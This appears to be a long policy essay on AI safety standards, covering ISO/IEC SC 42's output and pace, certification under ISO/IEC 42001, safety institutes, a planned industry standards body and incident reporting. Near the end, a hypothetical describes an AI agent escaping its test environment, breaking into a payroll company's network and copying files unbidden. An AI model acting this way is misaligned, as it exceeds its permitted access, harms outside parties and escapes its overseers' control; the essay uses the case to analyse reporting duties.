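Something similar happened with cigarettes. EU law limits their tar and nicotine and requires manufacturers to measure both with ISO methods, in which a machine smokes the cigarette. A Dutch anti-smoking foundation argued that smokers take in much more than the machine does, because their fingers and lips cover tiny air holes in the filter. If it was right, the limits protected smokers far less than they appeared to. The foundation also objected that the tobacco industry had taken part in ISO's work. In February 2022 the Court of Justice upheld the law's use of the ISO methods.

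Companies also have the most staff to send to meetings. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, found that more than half of the members of the European AI standards committee worked for companies or consultancies. European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to ensure that the public learns more about how these standards are made, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November.

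#### The reply

Defenders of the system point out that elected legislators set the requirements, and that the Commission can refuse to cite a standard that falls short of them. The European Parliament and national governments can also object to a standard, and since *James Elliott* the Court of Justice can interpret one. Companies can reject the standard and meet the requirements in another way.

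People outside industry also take part. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standards work, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. In *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the blogger adamleonsmith counts 17 partner and liaison organisations, including trade unions and equality bodies, that can comment on the committee's drafts. However, these organisations cannot vote, and small ones may not have time to comment on hundreds of pages.

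The Commission has also intervened directly. In *European standardization in flux*, Hennessy and Mügge found that its officials were exceptionally involved in working group discussions, especially on fundamental rights. Their evidence includes ten interviews and other conversations, many of them off the record, so readers cannot check all of it. They warn that such interference could damage the legitimacy of European standards. If officials closely shape a standard, it becomes harder to present as the consensus of independent experts, yet it has not gone through the procedure for making law either.

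The reply is convincing for EN 18286, which mainly concerns how a company organises its work. It is weaker for standards that set an acceptable error rate or a test for discrimination. The Commission can check that such a standard covers the right subjects, but it may not notice how a particular formula would affect job applicants. It would be better for legislators or a public authority to choose the type of fairness and the acceptable level of risk, and for engineers to work out how to measure them.

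Hadfield and Clark propose something close to this. Governments would set the required outcomes and license private regulators, and companies would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators. Clark works for Anthropic, which such a regulator might oversee. The regulators would also depend on fees from the companies they oversee, as ISO certifiers do, so the plan would work only if governments were willing to withdraw licences from lenient regulators.

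### Contracts, courts and insurers

The WTO's agreement on government procurement requires its members to base the technical specifications in public contracts on international standards where these exist. A hospital that buys AI software under such a contract can sue for breach if the supplier ignores the standard, even in a country with no AI law.

In negligence cases, courts can use a standard as evidence of what a careful company would have done, but following common practice is not a complete defence. In the American *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still held the owner liable. A developer that follows a weak industry standard for AI testing could be held liable for the same reason.

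The EU's new product liability rules treat software as a product and apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Courts must presume that a product is defective if the injured person shows that it did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. Both sides could use a harmonised standard to argue about whether the product met that requirement.

Insurers can make compliance with a standard a condition of cover, or charge less to those who comply. American fire insurers supported the testing of electrical equipment from the 1890s, when they were paying for fires caused by bad wiring. They could see from their claims which precautions saved money. Insurers have no comparable record of severe accidents with frontier AI, so they cannot yet tell how large a discount to give for following a safety standard.

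## What ISO and IEC have produced on AI, how fast and with whom

SC 42, the ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI, first met in Beijing in April 2018. It belongs to JTC 1, the joint ISO and IEC committee for information technology standards. ISO had at first excluded "societal concerns" from SC 42's programme. At the Beijing meeting, SC 42 asked ISO to reverse this, according to the meeting log kept by ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), and ISO agreed within weeks. SC 42's work has therefore included fairness and ethics almost from the start.

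### The committee and its output

The figures below come from ISO's committee page as archived in 2020 and from ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *JTC 1/SC 42 Business Plan* (2024) and *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025).

| | December 2020 | September 2024 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published documents | 6 | 32 | 40 |
| Projects in development | 22 | 44 | 61 |
| Participating members | 31 | 40 or 45 (the plan gives both) | 49 |
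| Observing members | 16 | 25 | 26 |

iTeh's *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*, a commercial catalogue page, gives a later, undated count of 45 published documents. Many of these contain no requirements. Of the eight documents SC 42 published in the year to September 2025, two were technical reports, which only describe a subject, and two were technical specifications. The backlog is also growing. At eight documents a year, the 61 open projects would take more than seven years to finish.

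SC 42 has five working groups of its own, on foundational standards, data, trustworthiness, applications and computing methods. It shares six more with other committees, on testing, health, functional safety (whether equipment fails safely), language processing, certification and finance. None of them deals specifically with frontier AI. The testing group comes closest, since in 2024 it was discussing a proposed standard on red-teaming large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

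Each group also plans ahead. In the 2025 plan, the data group intended to look at AI agents within a year. The computing group put a "potential AGI related topic" in its last category, five years or more away. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.)

### What the main standards require

| Standard | Published | Content | Certification |
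|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 | July 2022 | Terms and concepts | No |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | February 2023 | Guidance on managing AI risks | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | December 2023 | Requirements for managing AI in an organisation | Yes |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | May 2025 | Guidance on assessing an AI system's effects on people and society | No |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | July 2025 | Requirements for firms that certify others to 42001 | Accreditation bodies check the certifiers |

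In April 2019 the group drafting ISO/IEC 22989, the standard for AI terminology, still had five definitions of artificial intelligence, which it replaced with a single new one. The published text describes AI systems as pursuing "human-defined objectives", a phrase the OECD dropped from its own definition in 2023. Several legislatures have since followed the OECD, so the ISO/IEC definition matters mainly for other standards, which take their vocabulary from ISO/IEC 22989.

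ISO/IEC 23894 adapts ISO's general risk management guidance to AI. It helps organisations identify risks, assess them and decide what to do about them. Sankaran (2025), in *Enhancing Trust Through Standards*, argues that such voluntary guidance may be enough in the EU, where the law already requires risk management, but is weak in the United States. Sankaran, who works for the Indian company Tata Consultancy Services, reached this view by comparing standards with laws, which doesn't show how companies behave.

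ISO/IEC 42001 requires organisations to work out who an AI system could affect and to document the answer, but it gives only brief guidance on how to do so. ISO/IEC 42005 provides fuller guidance, which also covers effects from foreseeable uses that the developer did not intend.

ISO/IEC 42006 adds to the general rules for certifiers, for example by requiring auditors to have specialised knowledge of AI. It appeared 19 months after 42001. Anthropic announced its 42001 certificate in January 2025, so at least one leading developer passed an audit before the final rules for such audits existed.

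### ISO/IEC 42001 at an imaginary developer

Suppose that Larkfield, an invented company, sells a chatbot and is about to release a new model with some skill at hacking. To get a certificate, it would go through roughly these steps:

1. Larkfield chooses the scope, meaning the activities and AI systems that its management system will cover. It includes the chatbot and leaves out its research models.
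2. Its leaders adopt an AI policy, set objectives and assign responsibilities.
3. It writes down how it will assess risks and which ones it will accept. It then picks measures to deal with the rest and compares them with a list of 38 in the standard's annex. If it leaves one out, it has to justify the omission.
4. It assesses how the model could affect individuals, groups and society.
5. It builds, tests and runs the model according to these plans and keeps records.
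6. It audits itself, and its managers review the results and correct what went wrong.

A certifier then reads the documents, visits the company, interviews staff and inspects a sample of records. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit every year.

| Subject | What the auditor would check | What could go unexamined |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | A written scope that matches the company's activities | A more capable research model outside the scope |
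| Acceptable risk | A written limit with management approval | Whether the limit is low enough to protect the public |
| Tests before release | A plan, dated results and a decision | What the model can do when somebody tries harder |
| Effects on society | A completed assessment that staff have used | Harms that nobody at Larkfield thought of |
| Incidents | A log, and corrections that staff carried out | Incidents that nobody noticed or recorded |
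| Staff concerns | A working channel for reporting them | Whether managers were right to dismiss a warning |

Suppose Larkfield has a rule against releasing any model that solves more than 20% of a set of 50 hacking tasks. Its testers give a model one attempt at each task. The model solves eight, or 16%, and a manager approves the release. The auditor finds the rule, the results and the signature, all dated in the right order. Another laboratory then gives the model better tools and ten attempts at each task, and it solves 30, or 60%. Larkfield has followed its rule and still holds its certificate, but the model is much more dangerous than Larkfield's records suggest.

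A good auditor might have caught this, because ISO/IEC 42001 requires a way of assessing risk that can produce valid and comparable results, and one attempt per task is a poor way to find out what a model can do. The specialised knowledge that ISO/IEC 42006 requires of auditors makes such an objection more likely. But the auditor would be criticising the method from its documentation, since 42001 does not require anyone from outside the company to run the model.

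The certificate still has some value, because a company with no written limit, no test records and nobody in charge of releases would fail, and some AI companies probably work that way. But it is only evidence that a company is orderly, and the public would want to know more than that about a frontier developer.

### How long the standards took

Roberts and Ziosi report that ISO standards take 18, 24 or 36 months. The ISO/IEC JTC 1 log gives starting dates for several AI projects, which can be used to check those figures. In the table, a project starts when SC 42 approved it or agreed to hold a vote on it. The first two projects instead start at the October 2018 meeting, when they first appear in the log.

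For comparison, the last column counts OpenAI's main models: GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 (which powered the first ChatGPT), GPT-4, GPT-4o, o1, GPT-4.5, o3 and GPT-5. The numbers would be different for another developer or under a stricter definition of a new generation.

| Document | Start | Published | Months | OpenAI models released meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22989, terms | October 2018 or earlier | July 2022 | At least 45 | 2 |
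| 23894, risk management | October 2018 | February 2023 | 52 | 3 |
| 42001, management systems | October 2020 | December 2023 | 38 | 2 |
| 6254, explaining AI decisions | October 2020 | September 2025 | 59 | 7 |
| 8200, keeping AI controllable | April 2021 | April 2024 | 36 | 2 |
| 12791, treating bias | October 2021 | October 2024 | 36 | 4 |
| 42005, impact assessment | April 2022 | May 2025 | 37 | 6 |
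| 42006, rules for certifiers | October 2022 | July 2025 | 33 | 6 |

The average is 42 months, and none of the eight took less than 33. ISO starts counting only once members have approved a proposal, so the official times are a few months shorter for some of these projects. But the table leaves out early preparation. SC 42 set up a group to consider a management standard in October 2019, a year before it approved the plan for 42001. The slowest document, on explaining AI decisions, is a Technical Specification, which is supposed to need fewer rounds.

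SC 42 became slightly faster, but OpenAI's model releases sped up much more. OpenAI released two models during the 38 months that experts spent writing ISO/IEC 42001, and six during the 37 months of work on the impact assessment standard.

Slow drafting does little harm to a management standard such as 42001, which leaves out technical detail. It did more harm to the document on bias. SC 42 agreed to vote on that project in October 2021, 13 months before ChatGPT was released, and the document's title limits it to classification and regression, in which a system sorts cases into groups or predicts a number. It suits a program that accepts or rejects job applicants. By the time it was published, millions of people were using chatbots that write free text, and the document does not specifically address them.

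The vocabulary standard has lagged as well. SC 42 has been preparing an amendment to ISO/IEC 22989 to add terms for generative AI. In April 2024 it moved the amendment to a 36-month schedule, with publication due on 26 October 2026, according to committee resolutions published by BIS, India's national standards body. That is almost four years after the release of ChatGPT. New projects still start on 36-month schedules. One example, from ISO's list of new work (2025), is a planned specification on collecting language data.

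### Who takes part

By its own count, SC 42 has more than 800 experts, and about 250 people attend its main meetings, half of them online. A third of its member countries are developing nations. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees called AI the most diverse standards work they had been involved in.

Membership is a poor guide to who does the work, though. The same interviewees said rich countries sent much larger and more active delegations, while members from poorer countries often abstained. ISO/IEC rules do not count abstentions. If all 49 participating members vote and no observers do, a final draft needs 37 votes in favour to keep the negative share within a quarter. If 19 of those members abstain, it needs only 23, fewer than half the membership.

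Participation can be thin even in a country with a large software industry, such as India. BIS's *List of Experts registered in sub-groups of JTC 1/SC 42* records that two Indian experts who had offered to help with ISO/IEC 42005 gave "no further response", and that a third member of the same working group asked to leave it. Yet one committed person can achieve a lot, as when an Indian editor led work on SC 42's standard for managing big data projects, which began as an Indian proposal.

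#### China and the United States

The United States supplies the committee's chair and secretariat. Of the 19 leadership posts in the 2025 plan, Americans and the Irish standards body's nominees hold four each, Japan's three and Britain's two. China, Italy, France, South Africa, Switzerland and Australia have one each. Ireland's share fits badly with the theory that powerful states dominate. It may reflect the role of American companies, many of which have their European headquarters in Ireland, but the list doesn't show who employs the officers.

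China has concentrated on proposing and drafting standards. In October 2020, when SC 42 reappointed editors for 11 projects, one editor came from China and none from the United States. In November 2026, Chinese officials said that China had led work on 78 international AI standards, 29 of them foundational and 49 for particular industries (People's Daily Online, *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI*, 2026). *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准* (付, 2026), a fuller account in Chinese, places the 29 in ISO and IEC. If all 29 were SC 42 projects, China would lead more than a quarter of the roughly 100 that the committee had published or started by September 2025.

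That figure is probably too high, because other ISO and IEC committees also write AI standards. The officials also counted unfinished work and did not explain what "led" meant. The country that leads a project usually writes the first draft and helps set the project's scope, which gives it real influence, but it has only one vote.

One of China's examples is ISO/IEC 5259-4, which covers how to organise the labelling and checking of training data. A Chinese official said that European bodies had accepted it as an important reference for assessing compliance. Such a reference is much weaker than a harmonised standard, and China and the West are not divided on the subject.

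#### Companies and civil society

SC 42 does not publish a breakdown of its experts by employer, so nobody can calculate the shares of industry, government and civil society from its plans. Roberts and Ziosi conclude that companies still outnumber academics and civil society groups in standards work. According to their interviewees, some large technology companies place staff on several national committees. Such a company could try to influence the vote of each country where it has staff on the committee.

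Time is a larger obstacle than money for most outsiders. One interviewee contrasted well-paid experts who spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society representatives who struggle to find five. Five hours a week over three years is about 750 hours for a single standard. Another interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs over 18 months to feel comfortable with the process, which is half the length of a typical project.

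Travel adds to the cost, since recent main meetings were in Berlin, Vienna, Seoul, Versailles and Delhi. ISO also charges for the texts, about 200 Swiss francs for 42001 alone. In April 2023 SC 42 supported a request to make the terminology standard free.

Outside organisations can follow the work through liaison status. ISO's committee page lists Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law as liaisons, alongside many industry groups and other ISO committees, including those on photography and lifts. No AI safety institute is listed, but government institutes can still take part through their national standards body, as any other employer can.

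The European Ombudsman has pressed for more openness in European standards work but has no authority over ISO and IEC, which are private associations in Geneva.

Interviewees said that OpenAI and several other developers of advanced AI were largely absent from SC 42, which leaves the committee writing rules for frontier AI without many of the people who build it. These companies have little incentive to attend because their chatbots work well without common standards, and they prefer newer, faster groups.

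### Uptake of ISO/IEC 42001

Companies have adopted the management standard more than most of SC 42's work. Roberts and Ziosi found that companies such as Anthropic and Infosys were beginning to use it, but described this as the exception. Interviewees reported that adoption of international AI standards was generally low. Industry groups and government institutes publish competing guidance, and companies feel overwhelmed by the choice.

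Certifying the organisation also has a practical advantage over certifying a model, because developers change their models so often that a certificate for one version could lose its value within weeks. But an organisation's certificate may cover less than its reader assumes. The one Amazon's cloud business obtained in November 2024 covered four named services, so customers could not rely on it for any others.

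There is not yet good evidence on whether ISO/IEC 42001 changes what companies do. The first certificates date from 2024, so researchers would have two years of data on a fairly small group of companies. One of them, Anthropic, had published a safety policy before the standard existed, so most of what an auditor found there may not have been new.

Researchers could start with records that certified companies must keep anyway. They could compare, for example, how often a company delayed a release after an impact assessment in the year before certification and the year after. If the number stayed at zero, the assessments would probably be a formality.

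### The case for a narrower role

Roberts and Ziosi, both at Oxford, argue that ISO and IEC should leave the newest technical problems to others. They distinguish "leading-edge" issues, such as how to test a new capability, from "trailing-edge" ones, where experts largely agree on good practice. They say standards bodies should write general rules for trailing-edge issues and work with faster organisations on leading-edge ones.

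The argument is based on one example, fairness in large language models. Experts know several ways to reduce bias in a system that sorts job applications. It is much harder to say what would make a chatbot fair, because it answers countless different questions and other companies build their own products on it. A committee that decides by consensus has difficulty when its members do not agree on an answer.

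Fairness is also a matter of values, which standards bodies tend to avoid. An ISO/IEC report on bias treats it as a special case of inaccuracy and does not deal directly with fairness. Countries disagree about what is fair, too. The 80% test for selection rates comes from the United States, and an interviewee said a system built to follow it would be illegal in Britain.

One of the two alternatives Roberts and Ziosi considered was to let new organisations replace ISO and IEC, as the internet's engineers did with networking. They rejected this because companies have less reason to cooperate on safety than on making computers communicate, and because ISO and IEC already have a certification system and links to governments.

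The other was to speed up. ISO and IEC can, for instance, take a finished specification from an outside organisation and put it to a vote. That would still be slow compared with AI development, and a text that receives less scrutiny is easier for a company to shape in its own interest. Interviewees also found that wider participation had slowed the work, because people who joined late or came irregularly reopened nearly settled questions. A committee may therefore have to choose between working faster and including more people.

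Under their proposal, a standard might require Larkfield to test for hacking skills before each release, using a test from a safety institute or a group such as MLCommons, an industry body that publishes AI benchmarks. ISO's drafting rules allow a standard to refer to the latest version of another document, so the test could change without a new vote. But national bodies would then approve a standard without knowing what next year's test will contain. If the outside group made the test easier, every certificate based on it would become weaker.

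The study has limits, some of them acknowledged in the text. Fairness was not chosen as representative of every problem. On tests for dangerous capabilities such as hacking, an ISO committee would have fewer arguments about values, because few governments would defend a chatbot that helps criminals attack a hospital. But it would have even more trouble with speed, because attackers and models both change quickly. The proposal to leave detailed tests to others also holds for these risks, mainly because of the timetable.

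### The defence of slow consensus

ISO's *Harnessing international standards for responsible AI development and governance*, a policy brief by three of its staff, makes the opposite case. It argues that standards turn broad principles into concrete steps, give regulators in different countries the same technical basis and make independent checks possible. It presents standards bodies as a neutral place for engineers, officials, consumers and civil society to work out the social side of AI together. The brief also cites the United Nations' 2024 Global Digital Compact, in which governments called on standards bodies to promote compatible AI standards.

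ISO has an interest in this conclusion, but critics accept part of it. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees credited ISO, IEC and ITU with strong reputations, sound procedures and broad representation. SC 42 has kept American and Chinese experts in the same working groups since 2018, through years of disputes over trade and computer chips. Its texts also carry weight in trade law that a faster group of companies could not give them.

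The claim that slowness improves quality has less support. Some delay surely helps, since comments from dozens of countries catch errors and terms that don't translate. But ISO/IEC 23894 took 52 months even though it is only guidance and builds on a general risk standard that ISO already had. A researcher could test the claim by comparing early drafts with published texts and counting how many changes affected what a company has to do. If most changes only corrected wording, a shorter process would have lost little.

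A red-teaming standard would be harder to produce by slow consensus than ISO/IEC 42001 was, because red-teaming methods change with every new model. At the average pace of the eight documents above, the proposal the testing group was discussing in September 2024 would become a published standard in about March 2028.

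## Which venues suit which AI safety standards

Researchers have disagreed since at least 2019 about whether ISO and IEC can write the standards that AI safety needs. Peter Cihon, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that year for using these existing bodies. They already knew how to get experts from rival countries to agree, and firms worldwide followed their standards on information security and the environment. Customers, regulators and trade rules could press companies to follow AI standards too, without governments having to negotiate a treaty first.

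Cihon also saw gaps in the committees' work, warning that existing efforts might do little for "a culture of responsible deployment" (quoted in Fort 2024, *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*). Cihon urged leading AI laboratories to take part, but Roberts and Ziosi later found OpenAI and several others still largely absent. The mixed evidence on ISO 14001 is also a problem for Cihon's argument, which cited environmental standards as a success.

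### Proposals for new arrangements

Fort would give a larger role to AI safety institutes, government bodies whose technical staff test advanced models. An institute can represent the public interest, and it has test results that most national standards delegations lack. Fort compares three groups of countries that could write standards with the institutes' help:

| Group | Speed | Legitimacy | Expertise | Fort's example of a suitable standard |
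|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ten countries and the EU that signed the 2024 Seoul Declaration on AI | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other Seoul signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| The worldwide membership of SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability, the study of how a model works inside |

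The ratings are Fort's own judgements. They make sense for thresholds, because countries with a similar tolerance for risk should agree sooner. Interpretability is a less convincing example for the worldwide group, because a slow group with little expertise seems a poor choice for an unsettled scientific subject. Fort notes in the same paper that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) thinks interpretability needs more basic research.

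In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an organisation that would certify countries instead of companies. It would set minimum standards for how governments oversee civilian AI developers and check whether each government met them. Members would refuse imports of products that rely on AI from an uncertified country, and could also refuse to sell that country advanced chips. FATF uses similar pressure in banking, and the United States does so in aviation by stopping foreign airlines from adding American routes if their home regulator falls short of international safety standards.

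Such a ban could cost a developer far more than a fine. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion, 40% of it from member countries, would lose $8 billion a year, about 13 times its maximum fine of $600 million under the EU AI Act. But the company's home country might retaliate, as the United States threatened to do over the minimum tax. Customs officers would also struggle to identify the banned products, since a programmer can use a foreign model without leaving a trace in the finished software. The plan would probably work best against a small country that tried to attract developers with lax rules, and least well against the United States and China.

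*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews treaty proposals published since 2023 and adds another. Under its proposal, developers who train a model with more than an agreed amount of computing would face mandatory audits of the model, their security and their management. A network of safety institutes would oversee the audits and could order a pause. The treaty is "conditional" in that development could continue unless the institutes judged the risk unacceptable.

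Inspectors can check computing more easily than most other things, because large training runs need thousands of advanced chips and few companies make them. The right limit is much less clear. In the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, regulation starts at between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ training operations, a ten-thousandfold range. The limit also needs frequent revision. Suppose better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. After two years, a developer could stay just under a limit of 10²⁵ with a model that would once have needed almost 9 × 10²⁵. Some researchers want officials to revise the limit every couple of months, but one proposed treaty would require governments to meet only once a year to revise it.

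### What the safety institutes have tried

The treaty would give considerable power to a network that so far mostly exchanges information. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024 and now has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). The UK government announced the change and its own new role as coordinator in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

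The network's new name drops the word "safety", and its members don't all want the same thing from it. NIST (2026) said in February that the American centre would keep advocating for US interests in the network. A body that works by agreement among governments could hardly order an American company to stop training a model if the US government objected.

The network has had more success with shared experiments. NAAIMES's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes a joint test of how well models follow safety rules in different languages. All ten members except the United States took part. NAAIMES's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes a later exercise in which institutes tested AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks with tools. The tests covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity.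 Joint tests let the institutes find unclear instructions before a method becomes a standard, much as the internet's engineers did with draft protocols.

In July 2026, 20 months after it began, the network finished its first guidance. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises outside evaluators to define what they want to measure, consider whether the questions were in the model's training data, and compare automatic grading with human judgement on a sample of answers. It also advises finding out what a model can do with better prompts and settings. An evaluator who followed that advice might have caught the mistake at Larkfield, the invented company that gave its model one attempt at each hacking task.

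The guidance mainly covers capability tests that a machine can grade. It leaves out red-teaming, most questions about testing agents, studies of whether a model helps people do something dangerous, and advice on interpreting results. These subjects matter most for severe risks, so the omissions suggest that much remains unsettled. After the San Diego meeting, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported growing agreement on basic principles but said evaluators had yet to settle how to test whole systems, such as a model connected to tools and company data. The network plans to work on agents next, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

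Britain is also developing best practice directly with companies and hopes that some of it will become formal standards. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute explained that risks now emerge while developers are still building a model. A test just before release would come too late for these risks. The institute can publish quickly because it needs no international vote, but companies are free to ignore its advice.

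Developers can also stop cooperating. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) consider the institute highly effective and credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released. But it has no legal power to demand access to a model and depends on developers' goodwill. An institute in that position may hesitate to propose a practice that an important developer dislikes.

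### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google plan their own standards body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported in September, citing The Information, that they hoped to launch it by early 2027. The body would write standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In July he called for an American organisation, funded mostly by the industry, that would test the most powerful systems before release, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, a 2026 article in The Straits Times.

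The companies' model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokers. FINRA can fine or expel its members. Expulsion is a serious threat because most firms that deal in securities with the public must by law be members. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its decisions.

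The AI body would have neither feature under the plan reported in September. The companies had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order lacked enough support inside the Trump administration. Stan adds that nobody had defined the body's enforcement powers. Unless the law changes, a developer that disliked a decision could leave and keep selling its models.

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez agrees that AI needs guardrails but disputes who should write them and whose interests they protect. Suppose the new body required tests that cost $30 million for each model. A company that spends $3 billion on a model would pay 1% more, while a rival that spends $60 million would pay 50% more. The tests might be worth the money, but they would give the large companies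 an advantage over smaller rivals either way. The large companies could also set the standard too low by choosing tests that their own models easily pass.

Google DeepMind and Anthropic argue that industry practice can change quickly and, alongside government oversight, prevent a competitive "race to the bottom" (Borak, 2026, *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*). Developers also have most of the people and computers needed to develop new tests. These are good reasons to let companies write first drafts, but they don't show that companies should also approve the final text. The companies' argument also assumes government oversight, which the plan for the American body no longer included.

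Others would keep the final decision with government. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a federal regulator that would draw on industry practice but could never lower a standard below a level already set. That limit would stop companies from lobbying for easier tests, but it might make it hard to drop a demanding test that turned out to measure the wrong thing. Developers themselves disagree. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release, with governments building on industry methods but keeping authority over the requirements.

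### Matching tasks to venues

Much of this disagreement comes from treating "AI safety standards" as one thing, so the table separates them into seven tasks. Its ratings are judgements, and some are open to dispute. "Model weights" are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has a copy of the model.

| Task | Are the methods ready? | How often must the text change? | Gain from cheating | US and Chinese consent | Can outsiders check? | Most suitable venue |
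|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Mostly | Every few years | Very small | Helpful | Little need | ISO and IEC, with the OECD for legal definitions |
| Risk-management process | Yes, for general duties | Every few years | Moderate | Helpful | Yes, from records | ISO and IEC, with European bodies for EU law |
| Evaluation methods | Only for simpler tests | Every few months | Moderate | US needed for access to most leading models; China helpful | Yes, by repeating the test | Safety institutes, with ISO and IEC standards that refer to their tests |
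| Incident reporting | Partly | About once a year | Large | Both needed for worldwide alerts, but a smaller group can start | Partly, from logs and victims | Governments for the duty, a standards body for the form, regulators for enforcement |
| Security of model weights | Yes against ordinary thieves, less so against states | About once a year | Moderate | Not needed | Yes, by inspection and mock attacks | National security agencies and industry, building on ISO/IEC 27001 |
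| Capability thresholds | No agreed levels | Every few months | Large | US essential; China needed if rivals are to stop too | Only with access to the model | Regulators in like-minded countries, with advice from safety institutes |
| Limits on development | No | At short notice | Very large | Both essential | With difficulty; computing is easiest to track | A binding agreement that includes the US and China |

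Agreeing on vocabulary is much like agreeing on a format. People benefit from using the same terms as everyone else, so nobody needs to enforce them. SC 42 has been slow to add terms for generative AI. This is a nuisance, but engineers and lawyers can use other definitions in the meantime.

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* criticises international risk management standards as too abstract, too slow to change and not designed for frontier AI. It recommends combining them with companies' published safety frameworks. For instance, a standard could require Larkfield to set a limit on its model's hacking skills before seeing the test results, and to have that limit approved by somebody whose bonus does not depend on the model's release. Larkfield's framework would contain the limit and the hacking tasks.

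#### Protecting model weights

Companies already want to stop competitors from stealing their models, and much of the advice they need exists. *Foundational Security Practices*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, recommends combining ordinary software security with measures for risks specific to frontier AI.

Without regulation, AI companies will probably spend too little on security. Suppose the theft of a model would cost its developer $500 million and the public another $4.5 billion, because criminals would use the model. A security measure that costs $100 million lowers the chance of theft by five percentage points. It saves the developer only $25 million on average, so the developer has no financial reason to buy it. If we include the public's losses, it saves $250 million on average. A regulator would therefore have to require the measure or make the developer pay for more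 of the harm.

SC 42 would be an awkward place to write the most demanding security standards. Governments are the most likely well-resourced thieves. American and Chinese experts sit on the same working groups, and neither side would want to explain there how it keeps out the other's spies. National agencies can share such details with companies confidentially and leave the general requirements to ISO and IEC.

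#### Thresholds and who must prove what

Most leading developers accept the idea of capability thresholds. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) notes that every company policy it examined in 2024 used them. But each company sets its own thresholds, and one that has spent billions on a model has a financial incentive to conclude that the model falls just below them.

Experts also disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. According to Scholefield and colleagues, the researcher Luca Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to prove that a model is dangerous, and so will need tests that would convince the public. Righetti's example is a trial that measures whether an AI model helps non-experts make a biological weapon, by comparing a randomly chosen group that uses the model with one that doesn't. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would instead require developers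 to provide evidence that a model is safe.

Who bears the burden of proof affects which venue matters most. If governments must prove danger, they need well-funded institutes with guaranteed access to models. If developers must prove safety, a regulator needs the power to refuse approval and a standard for what counts as enough proof, which does not exist yet. Britain's AI safety institute has warned that today's evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

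OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* is closer to Miotti and Wasil's position. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Ideally, these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk used in other dangerous industries. OpenAI treats safety cases as a long-term goal and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. A regulator that required that rigour today would in effect halt frontier training, which some supporters of the approach would welcome.

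#### Limits on development

A limit on AI development is the restraint game with the highest stakes, so a G20 declaration, with no inspections or penalties, would be a weak way to enforce one. The Manchester Compact could still start negotiations on a limit. Microsoft also wants an evidence-based discussion of whether to put the most dangerous capabilities off limits, and of legal limits on developing and using them.

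Governments could begin with a like-minded group or with the United States and China. The like-minded group would probably agree sooner, but its members would hold back their own developers while Chinese companies continued. Talks with China would take longer and might produce a much weaker text. As a middle course, Fort suggests that the two countries begin with standards that build trust, such as incident response plans. This seems sensible, because each country would benefit from early warning of the other's accidents and would give up little in return.

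### Incident reporting from start to finish

Suppose that Larkfield, a company based in California, sells its chatbot in Europe and New York. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, one of its engineers finds that an AI agent left its test environment on Friday night, broke into the network of a payroll company in Germany and copied 400 files. Nobody had told the agent to do this. The break-in hurt no one, and the payroll company hasn't noticed it, so Larkfield could delete the files without reporting what happened.

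#### What governments must decide

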